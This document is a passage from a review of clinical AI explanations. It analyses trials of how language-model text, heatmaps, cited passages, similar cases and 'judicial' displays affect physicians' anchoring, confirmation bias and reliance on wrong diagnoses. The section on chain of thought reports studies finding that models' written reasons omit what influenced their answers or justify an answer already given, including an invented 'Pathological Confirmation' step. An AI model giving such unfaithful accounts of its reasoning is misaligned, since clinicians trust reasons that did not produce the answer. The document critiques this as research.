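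None of these experiments varied which cases appeared on the screen, although that choice matters most for confirmation bias. A direct test would have physicians record a diagnosis, then randomly show them either three cases that share the AI's diagnosis or two of those and the nearest case with a different diagnosis. The test should focus on patients whom both the physician and the AI misdiagnosed. If seeing the case with a different diagnosis counters confirmation bias, more physicians should look for evidence against their own diagnosis, for example by asking for the breathless woman's old BNP results. The test should also include patients whom both diagnosed correctly, to measure how often physicians abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing a similar case with a different one.

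## Written explanations from language models

A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write one word, or piece of a word, at a time, so that each fits what came before. Its written explanations do not come from a defined calculation on a model or its data, as feature scores, counterfactual rules and prototypes do. Given a patient's record and a diagnosis, a language model can write a paragraph that connects them whether or not the diagnosis is right.

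### Reasons written after the answer or before it

Sometimes a language model only writes reasons for a prediction that already exists. Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023), in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, had a language model explain how patients' complaints related to diagnoses that doctors or another model had assigned. The language model had no part in the diagnosis, so its text is at best a good guess at the reasons. GPT-4V also wrote reasons for existing predictions in the dermatology experiment.

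A language model can also write its reasoning before its answer, which researchers call chain of thought. The reasoning can then affect the answer, because the model generates each new word based partly on the words it has already written. For example, after writing "the fever suggests an infection", it is more likely to answer "pneumonia".

A language model's written reasoning can be an incomplete account of what produced its answer. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, cites work by Turpin, Chen and their colleagues in which models' explanations left out things that had influenced their predictions. It also cites Lanham and colleagues, who cut the reasoning off partway and asked for the answer. If the answer stays the same without the later steps, those steps probably didn't determine it.

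*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a related test in medicine. The researchers gave six language models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and had each model list the main clinical reasons for its answer. They then deleted one reason at a time from the question and asked again. Deleting a reason changed the answer only 23.3% of the time, and 19.2% of the time when the reason was a symptom.

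In their worked example, the researchers call the other reasons "post-hoc rationalisations", which is too strong. The breathless woman's swollen ankles made heart failure more likely but did not decide the diagnosis, so this test would count them as unused. When several good reasons support a diagnosis, losing any one of them may not change it. That may be why the answer changed less often when it was right (21% of reasons) than when it was wrong (40%). The researchers concede that a model may use a reason that fails their test.

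### A paragraph without the fever

Suppose the hospital adds a language model that explains each prediction in a few sentences. For the breathless woman, it might write:

> This 76-year-old woman has acute breathlessness and clear signs of fluid overload. Her markedly raised BNP indicates strain on the heart walls, and her swollen ankles fit with fluid retention. Together, these findings strongly support acute heart failure.

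The explanation cites real findings and its medical reasoning is sound, but it omits the patient's fever. On a SHAP chart, a physician might notice a zero beside temperature, or a bar pointing away from heart failure. A paragraph doesn't show what it leaves out, so she has to remember the fever herself, and she has little reason to if she already favours heart failure. The phrase "taken together" makes this worse by suggesting that the paragraph covers all the findings.

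An explanation that mentions the fever could do even more harm. The cruder version of the hospital's model does not use temperature, but the language model has the whole record and might write "despite her fever, heart failure remains the most likely diagnosis". The physician would then reasonably assume that the 0.78 already accounts for the fever and would not correct for it.

### Text, heatmaps or both

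*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested written explanations on 85 doctors and medical students, mostly from the UK and Romania. All could read chest X-rays, but none was a fully trained radiologist. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI named a single finding, such as pneumonia or heart failure, and the participant judged whether it was definitely, maybe or not present. The AI's prediction appeared alone for 20 X-rays, with a heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20 and with both for 20.

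The AI was correct on 70% of the X-rays. The researchers had trained it on radiology reports, using a design from 2022. It predicted the finding first and then wrote text to justify it.

Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. The researchers then selected 80 of 160 X-rays so that the ratings were spread fairly evenly over the scale. An explanation for a wrong prediction could still score well if it described real features of the X-ray that would be relevant to the suggested finding. The paragraph about the woman's BNP and ankles would score well on such a scale.

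Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. Text was especially misleading when it contained a lot of correct information. Participants were then about 10 points more likely to agree with a wrong prediction than when they saw no explanation.

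The text also helped in one situation, when the AI was right but the explanation was poor. Participants were then 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps. Both effects would occur if text made people agree with the AI more, whatever it contained. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% with the other displays, a difference of less than one X-ray in 20. Kayser and colleagues call the overreliance "severe", but that seems a strong word. Some of their differences were also no longer significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

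Text with a heatmap worked best when right predictions came with good explanations and wrong predictions came with poor ones. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. One plausible reason is that readers can check the text against the heatmap. For example, they can notice a problem if the text describes a white patch at the base of the left lung but the heatmap marks the right shoulder. But a hospital can't arrange for poor explanations to accompany wrong predictions, because it doesn't know which predictions are wrong.

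Participants still liked the text best. They thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both gave predictions of the same quality. They also spent no more time on bad explanations than on good ones.

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) also found that people liked explanations that did not reliably protect them from error. Its 33 participants, mostly physicians, preferred a written report with a box on the X-ray to seven other kinds of explanation. Across all eight kinds, half of the participants trusted wrong diagnoses. In one example from the paper, the diagnosis is "atelectasis", a partial collapse of the lung, but the report describes air outside the lung and calls the lungs otherwise clear, so anyone who read it closely would have seen that it did not support the diagnosis.

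### Step-by-step reasons and lists of diagnoses

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported a more favourable result in April 2026, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups of 23 to 30. The radiologists all diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and CT or MRI images, and typed each diagnosis in their own words. One group had no AI, and the other three each saw a different kind of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

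| Output | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 (first entry) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think that radiologists compared the reasoning with what they knew and so caught the AI's errors. *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a statement from LMU Munich, where several of the researchers work, makes the same claim.

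The last column supports this claim only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no reasoning. They also followed right diagnoses 94% of the time when the step-by-step explanation contained errors and 91% when it was correct. If they were checking the steps, the errors should have made some of them doubt the diagnosis, although a radiologist who recognises the disease can sensibly accept the diagnosis and ignore the reasons.

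Part of the gain probably came from better answers. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it explained its reasoning than when it gave only a diagnosis. That could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups of radiologists. The step-by-step group still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right.

The advantage disappeared, however, when the researchers analyzed only the eight of 20 cases in which all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis. The radiologists did so well that GPT-4 was presumably right about nearly all of these cases, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when it is wrong.

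The step-by-step text may have justified an answer the model had already given. The paper's example opens with the diagnosis, a melanoma that has spread from the eye, and then lists findings that support it. A language model writes in order, so reasons that come after the diagnosis can't have produced it. One of these reasons has the heading "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description includes no pathology result, only the fact that surgeons removed the eye partly to obtain tissue.

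### Why a list of alternatives might not help

The radiologists who saw a list of diagnoses most often followed a wrong first entry, even though a list ought to counter confirmation bias because it shows the physician rival diagnoses. For the breathless woman, pneumonia would probably come second.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing five diagnoses creates an illusion of completeness. They cite research on Fischhoff's fault tree, a diagram of possible causes. That research suggests that people who see many named options are less likely to think of missing ones. In the melanoma example, the five listed diagnoses did not include melanoma.

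This can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first entry was wrong, the radiologists could have found the right diagnosis second on the list.

The comments on the list may be part of the problem. In the example, they explain why each alternative is less likely than the first diagnosis. For the breathless woman, the list might read "pneumonia: possible given the fever, but less likely because of the high BNP and swollen ankles". This comment gives the physician evidence for pneumonia but also a reason to dismiss it.

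The comparison is also flawed because GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each format, and some wrong answers are easier to accept than others. For the melanoma patient, the list's first entry was "metastatic carcinoma", which is wrong but close, since it is also a cancer that has spread. The radiologists didn't record a diagnosis beforehand, so the experiment can't separate anchoring on the first entry from confirmation bias.

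### How far the two experiments disagree

Kayser and colleagues' warning concerns wrong predictions, while the 12-point gain that Spitzer and colleagues report covers all cases. The two experiments' results are more similar when only wrong predictions are compared. People did worse with text than with heatmaps in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, and no better with step-by-step text than with a nearly bare diagnosis in Spitzer and colleagues'. In both experiments, people followed incorrect text about as readily as correct text.

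The remaining difference could have several causes. Spitzer's participants were radiologists, who know more about what an image should show. Columbia DBMI likewise describes written explanations in dermatology as much less persuasive to people with more clinical training. The tasks also differed, in that Kayser's participants judged whether the finding named by the AI was present, which encourages them to look for signs of it, while Spitzer's had to produce a diagnosis themselves. The step-by-step explanations were also long, at about 190 words, and laid out the findings one by one, which in principle made the explanations easier to check.

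The AI's error rate probably matters less. Kayser's AI was wrong 30% of the time, and at that rate text alone and text with a heatmap came out about even. If they were exactly even, the loss of 7.3 points on wrong predictions implies a gain of about 3.1 points on right ones. With an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, like GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, text alone would lead by

0.8 × 3.1 − 0.2 × 7.3 ≈ 1 point

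Both experiments used old models. The GPT-4 version dates from February 2024 and was 21 months old when the radiologists saw its output in late 2025.

### Newer models and cited sources

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites reviews from 2026 in which clinicians who used a language model diagnosed better on average than clinicians alone. The results varied widely, and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

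In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged the visible reasoning of newer models, including OpenAI's o3 with access to tools. They rejected o3's reasoning in 50 cases, and in 49 of those they also did not rank its final output first. They may have ranked the output lower because of the bad reasoning, or they may equally have rejected the reasoning because they disbelieved the output. They still trusted some wrong outputs, more often from a reasoning model that didn't use tools.

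*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which physicians saw quotations instead of the model's own reasons. The system, CORA, retrieves passages from medical guidelines and a textbook, and Llama-4 Scout, a Meta model from 2025, uses them to answer questions. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

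Because the physicians answered first, the published totals show what happened in each combination of right and wrong answers.

| First answer and CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

A passage cited by CORA can be about the right disease without establishing the answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the citations seemed to make a large difference. Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a passage supported CORA, but in only 2 of 25 if they did not.

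These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so someone already inclined to switch may have judged a passage more favourably, which would be confirmation bias in favour of the AI. The rating would then be partly a result of being persuaded rather than the cause.

In 44 cases, the physician's initial answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, and the physician's final answer was wrong too. In 21 of these, the physician still ended with a wrong answer despite finding no passage that supported CORA's. Some physicians may have chosen a different wrong option from CORA's, so some of the 44 cases may not be false confirmations. The 44 cases make up about a third of the errors that remained, close to the share of false confirmations in the melanoma study.

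## Interfaces that make physicians test their own diagnosis

The explanations described so far mostly show why the system gave its answer. A physician who wants to know whether her patient has pneumonia therefore gets an explanation of why the model predicted heart failure. Some designers have instead built systems that start from the physician's own diagnosis, or from every plausible one, and give evidence for and against it. Several of these systems never show a prediction.

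### From recommendations to hypotheses

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a general approach he called "evaluative AI". The physician chooses which hypotheses to explore, and the system gives the evidence for and against each without recommending one. Physicians usually form a few hypotheses and look for findings that separate them. Miller argued that a system that recommends one diagnosis skips that work, and that explaining the recommendation doesn't restore it, because the physician can still only accept or reject the answer.

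If this design works, it should affect both anchoring and confirmation bias. Because the system gives no prediction, physicians can anchor only on their own first impression. The system also shows evidence against the favoured diagnosis that physicians might not have looked for, which makes it harder to search selectively. They can still weigh the evidence selectively by explaining away whatever the system lists.

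An earlier approach keeps the AI's recommendation but makes people think before accepting it. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such "cognitive forcing functions", including one that makes users wait for the advice and another that makes them give their own answer first (the human-first order). Participants, who were not physicians, overrelied on the AI less with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

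Teaching people to pause and test their own diagnosis seems harder than having software make them do it. Bach and colleagues cite a controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which medical students trained in cognitive forcing strategies made as many diagnostic errors as untrained students. Critics object that such studies bear little resemblance to real clinical reasoning, but the result gives designers some reason to build the pause into the software instead.

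### A thyroid prototype, step by step

Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for Complementarity*, describe a working prototype inspired by Miller's argument. It helps a clinician decide whether a patient's thyroid gland is overactive, underactive or neither. Behind it is a model trained on 7,142 public patient records, with 20 inputs such as age, medication and hormone levels. The clinician uses it as follows:

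1. The clinician examines the patient's record without the tool and forms a hypothesis.
2. On the first page, the clinician enters the record's number and selects the hypothesis from the three options.
3. The clinician chooses how many counterfactuals to see for each of the other two diagnoses, from none to ten, and how many similar cases. A tick box adds feature importance.
4. The tool displays the patient's values, the similar cases and the counterfactuals. If the clinician ticked the box, a chart shows which features count for and against the clinician's hypothesis.
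5. The clinician decides, or clicks a button to investigate another hypothesis.

Unlike an ordinary feature attribution, the chart in step 4 scores the features relative to the clinician's diagnosis, regardless of what the model would have predicted. LIME produces the scores by making many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, running them through the model and fitting a simple formula to the results.

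In the paper's example, the patient is 77 and has a TSH of 0.1. TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and it rises when the gland is underactive. The counterfactuals for an underactive thyroid have TSH values of 8.0 and 6.2, with most other values nearly unchanged. A clinician considering that diagnosis can see at once that the model would predict it only if the patient's TSH were far higher.

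The similar cases need more caution, because they aren't earlier patients. Software called DiCE generates artificial records that differ as little as possible from the patient's while the model still puts them in the same class. The diagnosis attached to each one is therefore the model's opinion, and a clinician who took it for a confirmed diagnosis would give it too much weight. (The paper is inconsistent here. Its list of inputs offers similar cases for the other two diagnoses, but the method it describes produces them for the patient's own class.)

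Even when the interface leaves out the prediction, a clinician can guess which diagnosis the model favours if one requires a tiny change to the record and another a drastic one.

The model was 99% accurate, but always answering "neither" would have been right for 89% of the records. Only 175 patients had an underactive thyroid, and the model's scores for identifying them fell as low as 0.75, so the counterfactuals for that diagnosis are probably the least reliable.

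Rubegni and colleagues had one endocrinologist try the tool in a 90-minute online workshop while thinking aloud. They state that the session was not meant to evaluate the system, and they did not test whether it improves diagnosis. The endocrinologist liked the tool and would recommend it to colleagues. He also wanted it to show feature importance every time, and to show five examples by default instead of three when a disease might be present. His comments are useful for the next version but are not evidence about anchoring or confirmation bias.

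### Similar cases on both sides

*Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 16 orthopaedists, of whom ten were specialists and six were residents, looked for fractured vertebrae in 18 spinal X-rays. For each X-ray, they recorded a diagnosis, their confidence and how difficult they found the case. A system then retrieved three earlier X-rays with known diagnoses: the two most similar ones with the same diagnosis as the physician's, and the most similar one with the opposite diagnosis. It offered no prediction of its own. The physicians then gave a final diagnosis.

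The table shows how often they changed their minds. The split between specialists and residents follows from the percentages in the paper.

| | Specialists | Residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 180 | 108 | 288 |
| Right at first | 137 | 90 | 227 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Right at the end | 145 | 88 | 233 |

Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which is not a significant improvement, although Ud Din and colleagues call it one in their review. The study's own test gives a p-value of 0.53, so a difference this large would not be unusual if the similar cases had no effect. That test treats the first and final diagnoses as if they came from unrelated groups. Comparing the 11 corrections with the 5 new errors suits the design better and gives a p-value of about 0.21, still far from the usual threshold of 0.05. The abstract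 is right that the display did not notably improve accuracy.

The misreading may have come from the paper itself, which reports a ratio called "technology impact" as statistically significant. The ratio compares the chances of a correct decision with and without support. But the published totals give an odds ratio of about 1.14, which is not significant because its 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.76 to 1.71, includes 1 (no effect).

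Cabitza and colleagues' conclusion that the system spared specialists one mistake in every six diagnoses is even more misleading. That would be 30 mistakes in 180 decisions, but the specialists corrected only ten and made two new ones, a net reduction of eight, or about one in every 23 decisions. The figure of six comes from converting a standardised difference between average scores, not from counting mistakes.

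The specialists made ten corrections and two new errors, which is still a promising result. A simple significance test gives a p-value of about 0.04, but it doesn't account for the same ten people making all these decisions or for the researchers having several subgroups to look at. None of the residents became more accurate, yet they rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did.

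The sensitivity and specificity in the paper imply that half of the X-rays showed a fracture. Five of the six extra correct diagnoses were for spines without a fracture and one was for a fractured spine, so the display mostly prevented false alarms. The researchers consider a missed fracture the more serious error, since the patient may go untreated, while a false alarm usually leads to another scan.

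Similar images can also mislead. One patient had a fracture that is hard to see on an ordinary X-ray, and the closest matches showed spines without fractures. A physician who had rightly suspected a fracture could have taken those matches as a reason to drop the diagnosis.

### How much the similar cases moved anyone

The orthopaedists corrected 11 of their 61 wrong diagnoses (18%) and gave up 5 of their 227 right ones (2%). In Wies and colleagues' melanoma count, where the AI gave a prediction, clinicians corrected 43% of their wrong answers and gave up 12% of their right ones. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that similar cases alone change fewer answers, both wrong and right.

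It is unclear why physicians kept the 50 wrong diagnoses. They may have anchored on their first diagnosis, and seeing two X-rays that supported it and only one that opposed it could have reinforced the anchoring through confirmation bias. But the images were also difficult, and some of the opposing cases may not have been informative.

After physicians saw the similar cases, their confidence rose about twice as often as it fell. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that this could mean they were satisfied with the tool, but greater confidence does not help a physician who has just found two similar X-rays to support a wrong diagnosis.

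The trial had no group that took a second look without the similar cases, so some of the changes might have come from the second look alone. The researchers estimated that detecting an effect of the size they observed would take about 6,000 decisions. Ud Din and colleagues also count this trial as a positive result for safety, but its design gave participants no wrong predictions to accept. That may be a good reason to use the design, but it isn't a finding of the trial.

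### A judge with two heatmaps

*From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) describes a second trial, which used heatmaps instead of similar cases. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists first diagnosed 18 difficult X-rays alone. They then saw heatmaps for both possible diagnoses, fracture and no fracture, with no recommendation about which was right. The paper calls this display "judicial" because the physician judges between two opposing arguments.

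Experienced participants became more accurate on the complex cases (p = 0.045), and confidence in complex diagnoses also rose. Participants with less experience benefited less from the display, and the researchers suspect that it demanded too much of them. The abstract gives an overall increase in accuracy of 0.24 without a unit. This may be a standardised effect size, since an increase of 24 percentage points would be extraordinary.

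A p-value of 0.045 in a subgroup is weak evidence. If the researchers had run an independent test for each of the four combinations of reader experience (experienced or less experienced) and case difficulty (complex or simpler), they would have had about a 19% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck.

In both trials, the experienced readers seemed to gain more. This makes sense because readers have to interpret the evidence themselves, and a resident may not know which of two similar spines resembles the patient's in the way that matters. However, the same research group ran both trials, each with 16 readers and 18 spinal X-rays, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Neither trial compared the new display with an ordinary prediction.

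In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (2025), Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza describe an experiment designed to make that comparison, but they were still collecting data at publication. Medical students and clinicians diagnose ten written cases. The first five come with a single recommendation and an explanation. The other five come with two competing diagnoses, each with its own justification, from either one system or two opposing systems. The researchers acknowledge that the fixed order is a weakness, because practice could improve the later answers.

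In *How to Explain in XAI?*, Fregosi specifies that the single recommendation is right for 80% of the cases and that participants always choose between two diagnoses. Someone who couldn't tell the diagnoses apart would therefore be right 80% of the time by following the recommendation, but only 50% of the time by guessing between the competing arguments in the judicial display. Fregosi expects the single recommendation to produce higher accuracy, but hopes the judicial display will give participants greater confidence and a stronger sense that the decision is their own.

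The justifications are also written to persuade and need not be factual. The judicial display presents a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis in every case, while the ordinary display does so in one case in five. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, people followed well-written reasons for wrong findings fairly readily. Seeing an equally persuasive argument for the other side might protect them, but the new experiment has to establish whether it does.

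### Three measures against anchoring in an eye clinic

Bach and colleagues studied physicians who already used AI every day. The eye department of Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark screens patients for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by high blood sugar. The department's software outlines two signs of the disease, bleeding and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and labels each image green, yellow or red according to how many it finds.

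When the software labelled all the images green, ophthalmologists spent about 5 seconds on each instead of 15. Bach and colleagues see the colours as an anchor. But the software is meant to help physicians spend less time on patients who are probably healthy, so this is a bias only if they take green to mean more than it does. There were signs that they might, as some didn't know exactly what the colours meant and one described a large tumour in an image labelled green. The software isn't built to find tumours.

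The researchers then designed a prototype with three measures against anchoring:

- "Hear the story first" hides the AI's marks until the physician has entered a diagnosis.
- "Decision justification" makes a physician who has found an abnormality write down the reasons before seeing the AI's result.
- "Consider the opposite" shows the AI's marks to a physician who has found nothing when the AI has found something.

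The last of these is narrower than what psychologists call "considering the opposite", because the physician doesn't have to imagine an alternative and is contradicted only when they might have missed a lesion.

When neither the physician nor the AI finds anything, the interface shows a banner saying that the AI agrees. Bach and colleagues added it because the ophthalmologists found the AI's agreement reassuring. It is an odd choice for a design meant to reduce bias, because false confirmation occurs when both miss something. A physician who overlooked the tumour would read that the AI had found no bulges or bleeding, and might feel reassured about the whole eye.

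Six ophthalmologists walked through the prototype and gave their opinions. Three couldn't imagine it making their diagnoses more accurate. The other three thought it would, but that it would also slow them down. Four found "consider the opposite" the most helpful for catching missed details. All six thought the measures could help inexperienced colleagues learn.

The physicians' main worry was time. Each patient has ten images of the retina, so going from 5 seconds an image back to 15 adds 100 seconds per patient. With 30 all-green patients in a day, that would add 50 minutes. One ophthalmologist said of writing justifications, "from an efficiency point of view—no thanks". Physicians already describe abnormalities in the patient's record, so the extra text felt like doing the same job twice.

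Some also disliked the idea of the software checking their work. One compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive and said a more capable system would be easier to accept. Bach and colleagues suggest making the measures subtler and using them periodically instead of for every patient.

The study didn't measure diagnoses or how long they took, so all the effects are predictions by the people who would use the system. They may overestimate the delay. When Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 radiologists for a provisional answer before showing them the AI's, the task took no longer than when the radiologists saw the AI's answer from the start. But an ophthalmologist who uses green labels to skip through images would clearly lose time if the labels came later.

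### When the extra effort might be worth it

Extra time and annoyance are easier to accept if a design prevents serious errors, but none of these trials shows that it does. Missing good advice could be a bigger drawback than the time or the annoyance. In the melanoma study, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points with the AI's advice, whereas the orthopaedists' accuracy rose by 2.1 points when they were shown similar cases, possibly by chance. Physicians lose much less from a hidden prediction when the system is no more accurate than they are.

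One compromise is to show the prediction after the evidence, so that the physician would consider the alternatives first and still get the good advice. Solomon and colleagues' 2-factor retrieval is a related compromise that keeps the prediction and adds labelled images to check it against.

Designers could also reserve the extra steps for difficult diagnoses. The harder the orthopaedists rated an X-ray, the more useful they found similar cases, and their confidence correlated moderately with their accuracy (0.48). A system that asked for more thought only when the physician felt unsure would probably catch many errors while adding little time. But it would miss the errors physicians make with confidence, where confirmation bias does the most harm. Turning on the extra steps at random for some patients, as Bach and colleagues' suggestion would allow, would catch at least some of those errors.

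Much of the case for these designs concerns skill. Cabitza and colleagues worry that physicians who receive ready-made answers will lose the ability to diagnose without them, though they concede that this still needs strong evidence. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) provides some support from an experiment with 628 people. Contrastive explanations, which explain the difference between the AI's choice and the one a person would probably make, improved people's later decisions without AI more than one-sided explanations did, and did not reduce accuracy with the AI. The experiment did not test physicians, but if the result held for them, it would be a good argument for keeping the AI's advice and explaining the difference between two diagnoses.

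### The breathless woman without a prediction

Suppose the hospital removes "heart failure, 0.78" from the screen and replaces it with a display of the kind Miller proposed. The physician enters heart failure as her hypothesis and pneumonia as the alternative. The system then lists how common each of the patient's findings is in the two diseases, using invented figures here:

| Finding | How common in heart failure, compared with pneumonia |
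|---|---|
| BNP of 900 | 2.4 times as common |
| Swollen ankles | 1.5 times as common |
| Fever | One fifth as common |

If the two diseases start out equally likely and the findings are independent within each disease, the first two rows give odds of 2.4 × 1.5 = 3.6, or a 78% probability of heart failure. The hospital's model also predicted 78%. Counting the fever lowers the probability to 42%.

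The list describes the diseases, whereas a SHAP chart describes the model. The fever therefore has its own row even if the hospital's model ignores temperature. The physician can also correct a row that doesn't suit her patient. Once she knows that this patient's BNP is always about 900, she can replace 2.4 with 1:

1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, or a probability of about 23%

The display makes this correction easy but doesn't prompt it. She would still have to think of the old results, unless the display also included the patient's previous values. If she is attached to the diagnosis of heart failure, she can read the first two rows, attribute the fever to a urinary infection and stop there. She would be right to do so for a patient who had both conditions. Such a patient could have the same three findings, and a physician who followed the list would then abandon a correct diagnosis.

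Miller's design also depends on the physician to supply the hypotheses. A blood clot in the lung can cause breathlessness too, but she didn't enter it, so the list contains no evidence about it. The system could suggest clots as a third possibility, but choosing which diagnoses to suggest is a form of advice, and a physician could anchor on those suggestions too.
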